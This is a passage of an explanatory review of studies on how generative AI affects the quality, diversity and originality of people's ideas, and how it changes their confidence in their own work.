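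Unsurprisingly, unusual responses do well on creativity and originality, because being unusual is much of what those words mean. Test scores and grades describe the writer, and strong students can have bad ideas. For someone who needs a workable idea, the most relevant outcomes are the quality and effectiveness of the advice to Becky. Their relationships with unusualness were close to zero (0.02 for quality and 0.04 for effectiveness), so people's more unusual advice was about as useful as their more ordinary advice.

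Moon and colleagues also compared people's uses for a brick with those from 66 AI models. Raters judged the human ideas furthest from the models' ideas to be somewhat more original, whereas distance from GPT-5-mini's ideas had made no clear difference to originality for the brick and the knife. The finding that distant ideas are no worse is therefore not limited to GPT-5-mini.

This study compares human ideas only with each other. It shows that those AI rarely produces are no worse than those it often produces, but it doesn't show that they are better than AI's own ideas. In the student-product study, GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas, but it may still have missed some good products that students had thought of.

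The two studies disagree about whether distance from AI is associated with lower quality. The most likely reason is that their raters judged different things. Shoppers tend to want products they can easily imagine using, while judges of creativity reward surprise. The tasks, AI models and measures of distance also differed, so it's hard to be sure.

A company that wants to find the best idea, and can afford to test a few extra, has some reason to add to the chatbot's list people's unusual suggestions, even ones that are only as good as the rest. Each suggestion is another chance to find a very good idea, and because it differs from the chatbot's ideas, it is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

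### Why might the company teams have done worse?

These results count against the general claim that AI produces average ideas. Two studies, one at Procter & Gamble and one of the MBA students' products, measured the spread of quality directly, and neither found that AI lowered the quality of the best ideas. *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity* reported a loss of top ideas, but its study was smaller and the loss may have been due to chance. The loss may also have been real, because the studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

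The most obvious difference is who produced the ideas. In the student-product study and *The Crowdless Future*, researchers collected ideas from GPT-4 systematically, so nobody could get bored, accept the first suggestion or reject a good one. Those studies show what the model can supply, which may be more than an office team gets out of it. Procter & Gamble's staff used the tool themselves, but they had a full working day and had to write five ideas. The company teams had about two hours and could stop when they liked. A team that stops early loses the benefit of quantity, which allowed the AI user to overtake in the invented example.

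The kind of problem is a less convincing explanation. AI helped the Procter & Gamble staff even though they, like Gohar and Utley's teams, worked on real problems from their own companies, which might seem harder for a chatbot than inventing a gadget for students.

Training could explain part of the difference. The AI users at Procter & Gamble had an hour of training and a document of recommended prompts, while the company teams had only a brief introduction. The prompts don't seem to have mattered much, since only 38% of the AI users tried them and those who didn't performed just as well. The rest of the training may still have helped, but every AI user attended it, so there were no untrained AI users to compare them with.

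The company teams may also have had a weaker model. They probably used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, while the other studies used GPT-4. GPT-4 was already producing most of the top student products in May 2023, so the company teams' poor results could reflect the limits of the free version more than those of AI at the time.

Even the stronger results are dated, because the quality gains at Procter & Gamble, in the student-product study and in *The Crowdless Future* all come from models released by mid-2024. Terwiesch and colleagues tested later models, including some from early 2025, but only to see how varied their ideas were. Today's models may produce better ideas than GPT-4 did, but the first three studies can't show whether the worst, middling or best ideas would improve most.

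## Do people who use AI end up with the same ideas?

Most experiments have found that people who use a chatbot produce ideas more alike than those of people working alone. The effect is small on average, though it was dramatic in a few tasks, and one large experiment found the opposite. Raters who score ideas one at a time can miss this similarity, because if twenty people hand in the same good idea, each copy may still score well.

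### How everyone can improve while the group doesn't

Suppose a company asks 20 employees for one idea each. Without AI, the ideas are all different, and their quality averages 5.0 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a chatbot, the average rises to 5.5 and the standard deviation stays the same. But the chatbot suggests only ten concepts, each equally often, and everyone who gets the same concept hands in an equally good idea.

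A typical employee's idea scores half a point higher with the chatbot, but the 20 employees together will submit only about nine different concepts. The company can expect the best of these to score 7.7, slightly below the 7.8 it can expect from the best of 20 unaided ideas.

With only five employees, the ideas overlap less, and the chatbot still raises the expected best score from 6.7 to 7.0. Overlap therefore does more harm as more people use the same chatbot.

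### Measuring how alike ideas are

Researchers usually compare ideas' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, using cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*, and |b| is the same for *b*. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Some researchers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. To score a whole set of ideas, researchers take the mean or median over all pairs, or compare each idea with the average of the others.

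A similarity score means little on its own, because two quite different ideas can get a high similarity score just by answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of AI answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored about 0.11. To say that a set of ideas is unusually uniform, researchers therefore need a comparison group doing the same task.

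Varied wording can also hide similar ideas. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, which draws on 372,793 essays from four US universities, proposes that AI can make vocabulary more diverse while the underlying ideas become more similar.

A simpler measure is the share of unique ideas, meaning those that don't overlap with any other in the set. Somebody has to decide what counts as an overlap, though. The share also depends on the size of the set, because each idea has more chances to match another in a larger set.

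### Stories that drifted together

Doshi and Hauser's story experiment provided some of the earliest evidence that AI can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. The 293 writers each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third had no AI, another third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five.

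Six hundred other people rated the stories. Access to five AI-generated ideas raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. "Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. The writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

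The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with access to one AI idea and by 0.7 points with five. These changes are small, but the scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about four points more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were.

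The study's design may have added to the convergence. Writers couldn't write their own prompts, and everyone with the same topic sent GPT-4 the same request. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* describes a follow-up that varied the prompts by having the AI adopt ten different personas.

### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

In Lee and Chung's *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (2024), people worked on everyday problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenager, repurposing unused items or designing a new kind of dining table. Some used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and wrote their own prompts. Others used Google or worked without help.

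According to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*, ordinary people and business experts rated the ChatGPT ideas as more creative without knowing which ideas came from ChatGPT. Rice Business' *AI Is Providing a Fresh Perspective to Everyday Problems* puts the average advantage at 15%. ChatGPT was better at small improvements to existing things than at radically new ideas. Its suggestions for the dining table included one that rotates and one with adjustable height.

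Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, with gains of between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations. They also found no sign that people who spent longer on the task improved on what ChatGPT gave them. They could have missed a small benefit, because time is a rough measure of effort and the reported figures imply a sample of only about 95 people. But Lee and Chung had also found that raters liked ChatGPT's ideas about equally whether or not people had modified them. If the participants added little, most of the ideas in the ChatGPT group came from ChatGPT.

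Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same data in 2025 to see how much the ideas differed. The most striking result came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people working without ChatGPT were all unique.

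The toy task was an extreme case, but across the five experiments, ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that one experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, possibly because the task left little room for variety.

Outside help alone doesn't seem to make people's ideas converge. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. A search page offers many sources to choose from, rather than a finished answer like ChatGPT's.

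Lee and Chung's finding and the reanalysis can both be true. A rater who sees one Build-a-Breeze Castle may reasonably find it creative, because they can't tell that eight other people had the same idea.

People who use AI may not notice that their ideas resemble other users' ideas. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that offers prompts for creative work. Each person's own ideas were about as similar to one another with either tool, but ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT.

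### Why separate users get the same suggestions

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece at random but favouring those it calculates to be more likely. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different replies, but both replies come from the same set of probabilities. Meincke gave Knowledge at Wharton this explanation for the repeated ideas, and added that participants often used similar prompts. People working alone draw on different memories and experiences, so their ideas are less likely to overlap.

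A chatbot doesn't have to be very repetitive to produce a figure like 94%. Suppose 30 people each take one suggestion from a chatbot that has ten equally likely ideas. Each person has only about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting an idea that none of the other 29 gets, so about 95% of the ideas would overlap with at least one other. If the chatbot had a thousand equally likely ideas, only about 3% would overlap.

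Real AI models favour some ideas over others. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Training may strengthen this tendency. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that models trained on people's preferences between answers produced less varied output than models trained on examples of good answers.

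### Does it help to use different chatbots?

If people who use AI had similar ideas only because they all used ChatGPT, they could avoid this by using different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this with 22 language models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company. The models and people took three tests. The first was the alternate uses task. In the second, participants started with a word such as "snow" and repeatedly wrote down the next word that came to mind. The third asked for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

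The models and people scored about equally for individual originality, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The table shows the average cosine distance between the responses of two different models or two different people. A higher figure means more variety.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

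Some of the gap in the alternate uses task may have come from how the models phrased their answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. The other two tests asked only for single words, so phrasing can't explain the gap there.

Using models from different companies made hardly any difference. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies. Asking for bold and original answers, with the promise of a $200 reward, raised the seven models' variety from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below people's 0.74. These results suggest that trying five different models, as Meincke has recommended, would add only a little variety.

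*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on 100 open-ended requests that resembled what people ask chatbots. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. These scores look less remarkable given that Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.7 between different ideas on the same subject. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some real convergence in Jiang and colleagues' data, where pairs of answers to the same request passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

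Companies train their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web text, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and similar fine-tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote, though companies keep too many details secret for anyone to be sure.

Newer models don't seem to give more varied answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues reran one of Jiang and colleagues' measurements on a set that included models from 2026, repeated answers from the same model were about as similar as before.

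*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled the results of 19 studies and found that AI made people's output slightly more alike. To be included, each study had to compare people using AI with people working alone, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. People's ideas may converge less than the models' do because people who use chatbots can still choose, edit and add ideas of their own.

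### A chatbot or a colleague?

Clin Lai, Simone Luchini, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Roger Beaty compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot. The partners took turns suggesting uses for everyday objects and writing stories. Lai and Beaty describe the results in McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for Penn State University.

People working with the chatbot came up with about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for the human pairs, and their ideas at first seemed more original. But the chatbot's ideas averaged about 13 words, while the human pairs' ideas averaged only three. The advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

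The human pairs had more varied ideas than the people working with a chatbot, and the gap grew as they continued. This is partly to be expected, since human partners differ from one another and all the chatbot users had much the same partner. But people's own contributions, leaving out their partners', were also more varied when the partner was human. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the chatbot. Since everyone had a partner, the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot reduced variety or human partners increased it.

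### When AI ideas made a group more varied

Seeing other people's ideas can also make ideas converge. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 844 people gave creative uses for everyday objects. Before giving each idea, they ranked a set of examples by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were the six latest ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, some or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label to show this.

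Each participant's idea then became an example for the next people in the same condition. The researchers started again with fresh examples after every 20 responses, which let them watch many small chains of ideas develop.

The groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas than the control group. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the effect was 0.31 when the AI examples were labelled and 0.26 when they weren't. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. The ideas were no more creative in any condition.

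In the control group, the ideas within each chain became more alike as people read and built on their predecessors' suggestions. In chains where people saw many AI examples, diversity stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The AI ideas came from outside the chain, so they could interrupt this convergence.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that seeing AI ideas may have a different effect from working with a chatbot. Their participants saw a mix of AI and human ideas and then had to come up with their own. A chatbot user can ask for an answer and submit it unchanged, as many of Lee and Chung's participants may have done.

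This can't fully explain the disagreement with Doshi and Hauser, whose writers also read AI ideas without conversing with GPT-4. The comparison groups probably matter more. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who had seen no ideas, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group had read six ideas from other people. Reading AI ideas could make people's ideas more alike than working alone would, but less alike than reading one another's ideas would. Neither experiment included both comparisons, so this remains a guess.

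A team that brainstorms aloud is more like Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group than like a writer working alone. A few suggestions from a chatbot might add variety to the team's discussion, even if the same chatbot would reduce variety among people working separately.

### When does it matter?

Some questions have only a few good answers. If ten people ask a chatbot how to remove a wine stain and all get the same effective method, the similarity does no harm. Researchers can judge whether a task is like this by checking how much people's answers vary without AI. In the toy task, the ideas people had without AI were all different, so ChatGPT users hadn't just found the one good answer.

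The river metaphor is harder to judge because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

Similarity also matters less when people don't need to stand out. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review, distinguishes raising the average quality of routine creative work from goals that depend on variety. A hundred shop managers can all send customers the same well-written apology. A company choosing a new product gains little from seeing the same concept nine times, though how much it loses depends on whether the missing ideas were any good. A rival that asked a chatbot the same question may also have the same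 concept.

Using AI may still be sensible for a single writer because it improves their story, even though readers end up with a less varied selection. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off.

Overlap can also mislead whoever chooses between the ideas. When nine people who worked separately propose the same toy, a manager might take their agreement as a sign that the idea is good. If all nine got it from ChatGPT, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because it may show only that the chatbot often suggests that toy.

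## Does using AI make people more or less sure of their ideas?

Some experiments have found people more confident after using AI, some less confident, and some no different. The results differ partly because the researchers asked people to rate different things. Gohar and Utley asked company teams how confident they were in their ability to solve problems, and found that their confidence rose. Researchers in other studies asked about one finished idea, a test score or the AI itself.

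### Better proposals, lower expectations

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that AI users at Procter & Gamble wrote better proposals on average than people working alone without AI, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposals to rank in the top 10%.

The AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top tenth, though about 11% of their proposals reached it, compared with 5.8% of the other group's. The researchers describe "a disconnect between actual and perceived performance", but the gap in expectations alone doesn't show which group judged itself better. If, for example, 21% of the AI users and 30% of the people without AI had expected a top place, both groups would have been too hopeful, the AI users less so. If the figures had been 3% and 12%, the AI users would have been too modest.

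Positive emotions (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) rose more among AI users than among people working alone without AI. The researchers asked about emotions before and after the task, and the difference in the increase was 0.46 standard deviations for solo AI users and 0.64 for pairs with AI.

If the tool made the work easier, Moore and Healy's account of confidence would predict the opposite result, because people tend to think they rank higher on easy tasks. Perhaps this didn't happen because AI users assumed their colleagues had the same tool, and so had less reason to expect to stand out. This is only a guess, since the researchers didn't ask participants what they assumed.

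### Stories that only the readers rated higher

Doshi and Hauser also asked the writers to rate their own stories for novelty and usefulness. Readers gave higher scores to stories by writers with access to AI ideas, but the writers' own ratings did not differ significantly between those with access and those without.

The writers may not have noticed that the AI had helped, since each wrote only one story and couldn't compare it with the one they would have written alone. The study was also less able to detect a difference in self-ratings than in readers' ratings, because 600 readers rated six stories each, for about 3,600 ratings, while each writer supplied only one set. Doshi and Hauser could therefore have missed a modest rise in the writers' opinion of their work.

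Still, the experiment gives no sign that AI made people overrate their stories. If the self-ratings really stayed level while the stories improved, writers with AI rated their stories lower, relative to their quality, than writers without AI did.

### Design students who felt less creative

Two small studies found that students were less confident on some measures when they used AI. For *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 user-experience design students worked on briefs for shared spaces, such as a place where citizens could meet developers and government. Each student produced three concepts without AI and then three with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, as homework over two weeks.

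After each set, the students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. For "I am confident I came up with creative ideas", the median was 4 before the exercise, 4 after the unaided concepts and 3 after the ChatGPT concepts. Median confidence in their design choices was also 4 without ChatGPT and 3 with it. Both differences were statistically significant, but with so few students the true drops could be slight.

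Two professional designers rated the concepts without knowing which ones had AI help and found no clear difference in creativity. The students, however, thought their ChatGPT concepts were less useful than their unaided ones.

Every student used ChatGPT second, because Krajcer and colleagues didn't want its suggestions to influence the unaided concepts. By then the students may have been tired of the brief. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people's opinion of their own creativity fell during the session even when they worked without AI, so some of the drop among these students might have happened without ChatGPT. Only 35 of the 96 students on the course completed all the research materials, and the others may have had different experiences.

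Students may also have given lower ratings because the ideas were not entirely their own. The statement was about what "I" came up with, so a student who had taken an idea from ChatGPT had good reason to agree with it less. In written comments and interviews, 16 students described feeling less ownership of their ideas or less pride in them. One compared ChatGPT to a teammate who had created an idea that the student then had to develop. Students could feel this way without thinking their ideas were bad.

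Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, compared two groups to avoid the problem of order. Thirty-six students, mostly without architectural training, spent 30 minutes sketching a design for a research laboratory, then had another 30 minutes to revise it. Half, chosen at random, used the image generator DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, and the other half looked for inspiration on ArchDaily, an online collection of real building projects.

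After each phase, the students answered two sets of questions about creative self-efficacy. One set was about the task, including whether their responses had been creative, and the other was about themselves in general, including whether they had a good imagination. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

| Measure | Image search, before and after | AI images, before and after | Difference in change, in standard deviations |
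|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity on this task | 3.47 → 3.86 | 3.56 → 3.56 | −0.48 |
| Creativity in general | 3.54 → 3.74 | 3.80 → 3.57 | −0.54 |

The differences in confidence about general creativity and about the task were almost the same size, but only the first was statistically significant because the task measure was less precise. This gives little support to Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that AI may affect broad beliefs about oneself differently from confidence in a particular task. About half of the difference in confidence about general creativity also came from the image-search group becoming more confident.

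This result is weak evidence that AI lowers confidence below what it would be with no tool. Nobody revised their design without help, so the comparison shows only that students felt less creative after using AI images than after browsing real buildings. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero (0.02 standard deviations) to more than a full standard deviation. The study also can't show whether the students were right about their work. The eight judges found no clear difference in performance between the groups, but they agreed with one another so little that they could have missed one.

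### Estimating a test score

Researchers can check confidence more directly with reasoning problems that have right answers, by subtracting a person's actual score from the score they think they got. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) did this with 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

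In the first of two studies, 246 people worked on the problems using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in earlier research. Those people averaged 9.5 correct answers and, according to a statistical model, were less prone to overestimate their scores.

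The two groups took part in different studies, though, so they may have differed in more than their use of AI. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recruited a comparison group for the second study. They also promised a £0.50 bonus for accurate estimates, in case people in the first study hadn't tried hard to judge themselves.

| Group in the second study | People | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
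|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

People with ChatGPT solved 3.6 more problems than people without it, and their estimates of how many they had solved were about 3.5 higher. Their confidence therefore rose almost as much as their performance. Both groups were overconfident.

AI may still have made people's self-assessments slightly worse in a way that these averages don't show. A person who gets 13 right out of 20 can overestimate their score by at most seven points, while a person who gets 10 right can overestimate by ten, so the same error is a larger share of the possible overestimate for an AI user. The groups may also have become less comparable, because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. But the raw scores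 don't support the popular conclusion that ChatGPT caused the overestimation.

In the first study, people overestimated both ChatGPT and themselves. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, about two more than people in the earlier research managed. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they had solved "using the AI", so a high estimate could reflect too much faith in the chatbot, in themselves or in both.

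The size of the error therefore depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4o got about a third of these problems wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) later reported that a language model answered every question correctly on an official LSAT. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed that they got 17 out of 20 right could be underestimating their score.

### Could they tell which answers were right?

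In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after every problem. The ratings averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. To measure resolution, or how well the ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly.

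The average person scored 0.62, and the ratings of 36 of the 246 people were no better than chance. A person who knows that about a third of their answers are wrong, but can't tell which, doesn't know what to check. All 246 people used ChatGPT, so these figures don't show whether it made their judgement worse.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that ChatGPT removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most. But the lowest-scoring group in the first study still overestimated by 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. The statistical model separated the optimism that everyone shared from any extra unreliability in weaker performers' judgement, and only the extra unreliability disappeared. ChatGPT had also pulled many people's scores towards 14, which left smaller differences in performance to misjudge.

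### Advice on planning a camping trip

Planning an event is closer to generating ideas than solving an LSAT problem is, because there are many acceptable answers. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan a camping trip, a dinner party, a staff retreat and a recruitment event. Before and after each plan, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. As advice, the researchers gave everyone the same ready-made GPT-4 plan for each event, after secretly removing important steps.

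The 200 people in the first study could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of the events. Confidence in the AI rose more among those who asked for advice, while self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. But people who were already sure of themselves were more likely to decline, so these differences don't show how the advice affected confidence.

In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 146 people to get advice on the second and third of four events and 154 to get none. The advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On average, the two groups were equally confident in themselves after the task, so the figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that the advice raised self-confidence too.

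The advice moved people's self-confidence slightly towards the average. People who began one standard deviation below the average finished about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, and those who began one standard deviation above finished about 0.11 lower. This effect only just reached statistical significance. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the advice had no detectable effect on self-confidence.

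To test calibration, Colombatto and colleagues had GPT-4 count how many steps from a model plan each person had included. In the second study, plans written with advice covered 56% of the steps and plans written without it covered 44%, though GPT-4's count may have been biased towards plans based on its own suggestions. More confident people wrote somewhat more complete plans, and the advice made no clear difference to that relationship. In the first study, among people who had asked for advice, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans. This reversed relationship appeared only where people had chosen to get advice, so it may mainly reflect which people ask for help, rather than an effect of the advice.

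This test shows whether the more confident people did better, but it can't show whether anyone was too confident, because a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular number of completed steps. People who had seen the advice included 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed from it, compared with 25% for people who had seen no advice, although both groups were equally confident on average. This is a sign that people hadn't examined the advice closely.

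### Why do the results differ?

The table compares AI's effect on people's confidence with its effect on their work. Two papers each include two studies that differ in whether they were randomised or had their own comparison group. The table uses the second study from each.

| Source | What people rated | Confidence with AI | Work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Whether their proposal would reach the top 10% | Lower | Better |
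| Doshi and Hauser | Their own story | No clear difference | Better |
| Krajcer and colleagues | Their creative ideas and design choices | Lower | No clear difference |
| Xiao and colleagues | Their creativity in general | Lower than with image search | No clear difference |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their score out of 20 | Higher | Better by a similar amount |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Their confidence in planning the event | No average difference | More complete |

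Researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations. The best supported is that confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI respond differently. Colombatto and colleagues measured both in the same people after the same advice, and only confidence in the AI rose on average. A question about the joint result, like the one about LSAT scores, can reflect both kinds of confidence.

The difference between a score and a rank may matter too, but none of these comparisons isolates it. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to estimate both. The average participant claimed to have done better than 69% of the others, so people using AI can overrate their rank as well as their score. But everyone in that study had ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered their expected rank. The result is also compatible with the one from Procter & Gamble, because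 someone who expects to beat 69% of their rivals would still answer "no" when asked if they will place in the top 10%.

The hour of training that Procter & Gamble's AI users received is another possible explanation. It may have taught them to be wary of the tool or made them feel like beginners, but the study can't test this because everyone who used the tool was trained. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. This is weak evidence about training, since the correlation was only 0.21 and knowing about AI isn't the same as having been taught to use it.

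People may also judge their work by how it felt to do it. Krajcer and colleagues' students reported less energy, flow and confidence when they used ChatGPT. At Procter & Gamble, however, AI users felt more energetic and less frustrated but still expected less of their proposals. Xiao and colleagues found no clear difference in mental workload between their two groups, even though the groups' confidence differed. Feelings about the work therefore don't explain all the results. None of these researchers tested the idea directly by making the same AI-assisted task feel easier for some people than for others.

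None of the studies showed people how their work had scored before asking how confident they were, so feedback can't explain why the studies disagree. The lack of feedback might explain why people's judgements were often poor. Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated about as much when they expected a bonus for accuracy as they had in the first study without one, which suggests that they lacked information more than motivation.

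### Does AI separate confidence from performance?

In the essay *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026), an independent researcher, rejects the common claim that AI simply makes people overconfident. Koch argues that AI weakens the usual link between the quality of people's work and their ability. A beginner's report usually reads like one, so its quality helps the writer judge their own ability. But with AI, a beginner can hand in a report that looks like an expert's without knowing enough to find its mistakes.

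Koch's model has three parts:

- The work improves much more than the person's understanding of it.
- People judge their ability by the quality of the work.
- The match between their confidence and their actual ability gets worse, or at least doesn't improve.

Koch supports the second part with experiments on how people judge AI answers. In one, with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it, which is some of the more direct evidence that feedback matters.

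The experiments on ideas fit this part of the model poorly. If people judged themselves by the quality of their output, Procter & Gamble's AI users and Doshi and Hauser's writers should have become more confident. Koch allows for exceptions, such as people with enough expertise to judge the work independently. That exception could apply to the Procter & Gamble staff, who had worked at the company for about 11 years on average, but not to Doshi and Hauser's writers, who were not selected for skill.

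The LSAT results are central to Koch's case, and they fit the second part of the model better, since people's estimates rose along with their scores. But Koch says the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI, and in the second study it was no wider with AI than without it. Under the third part of the model, this would still count as a separation, because calibration hadn't improved. By that standard, though, a tool could raise people's scores and their confidence by the same amount and still be counted as separating them.

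These studies measured the work and not how well people understood it, so the first part of Koch's argument remains largely untested here. There is better support for a more modest version, that a change in confidence doesn't reliably show whether the work has changed. AI users became less confident both at Procter & Gamble, where their proposals improved, and on the design course, where the experts saw no difference.

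## How well do people choose and create on their own after AI help?

Researchers have used confidence ratings to study people's judgement. They have also looked at which ideas people choose from their own, and how well people think of new ones after they stop using the chatbot.

### Picking the best of five

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study at Procter & Gamble, everyone wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their highest-scoring idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI, which is still better than the 20% expected from random picks.

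The researchers plot these figures with standard errors but report no significance test. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on the 13-point gap is about 11 points, so the gap is probably not just chance but could be anywhere from 2 to 24 points. The pairs without AI were also the most accurate of the four groups, and picking the best group after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its lead.

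For people working alone without AI, the article shows the result only in a chart, with no number in the text, so it is hard to say how much AI affected solo workers. The researchers write that people without AI seemed to choose better in general, but elsewhere they credit the advantage to human teams. Pairs with AI chose less accurately than pairs without it. Having to defend their favourites to a colleague who disagrees might help people choose, but both kinds of pair had a colleague to argue with.

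Despite this, the ideas that AI users chose were better on average, because their lists were better. Suppose that ideas average 5.0 out of 10 without AI and 5.5 with it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 either way, and that people who miss their best idea pick one of the other four at random. Without AI, someone who finds their best idea half the time can expect to choose one scoring about 5.7. An AI user who finds it 37% of the time can expect about 5.9. If she chose as well as the unaided pairs, she could expect nearly 6.2, so poorer choosing lowers her expected score by about 0.3 points, less than the half point she gained from the AI.

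### Did AI users have a harder choice?

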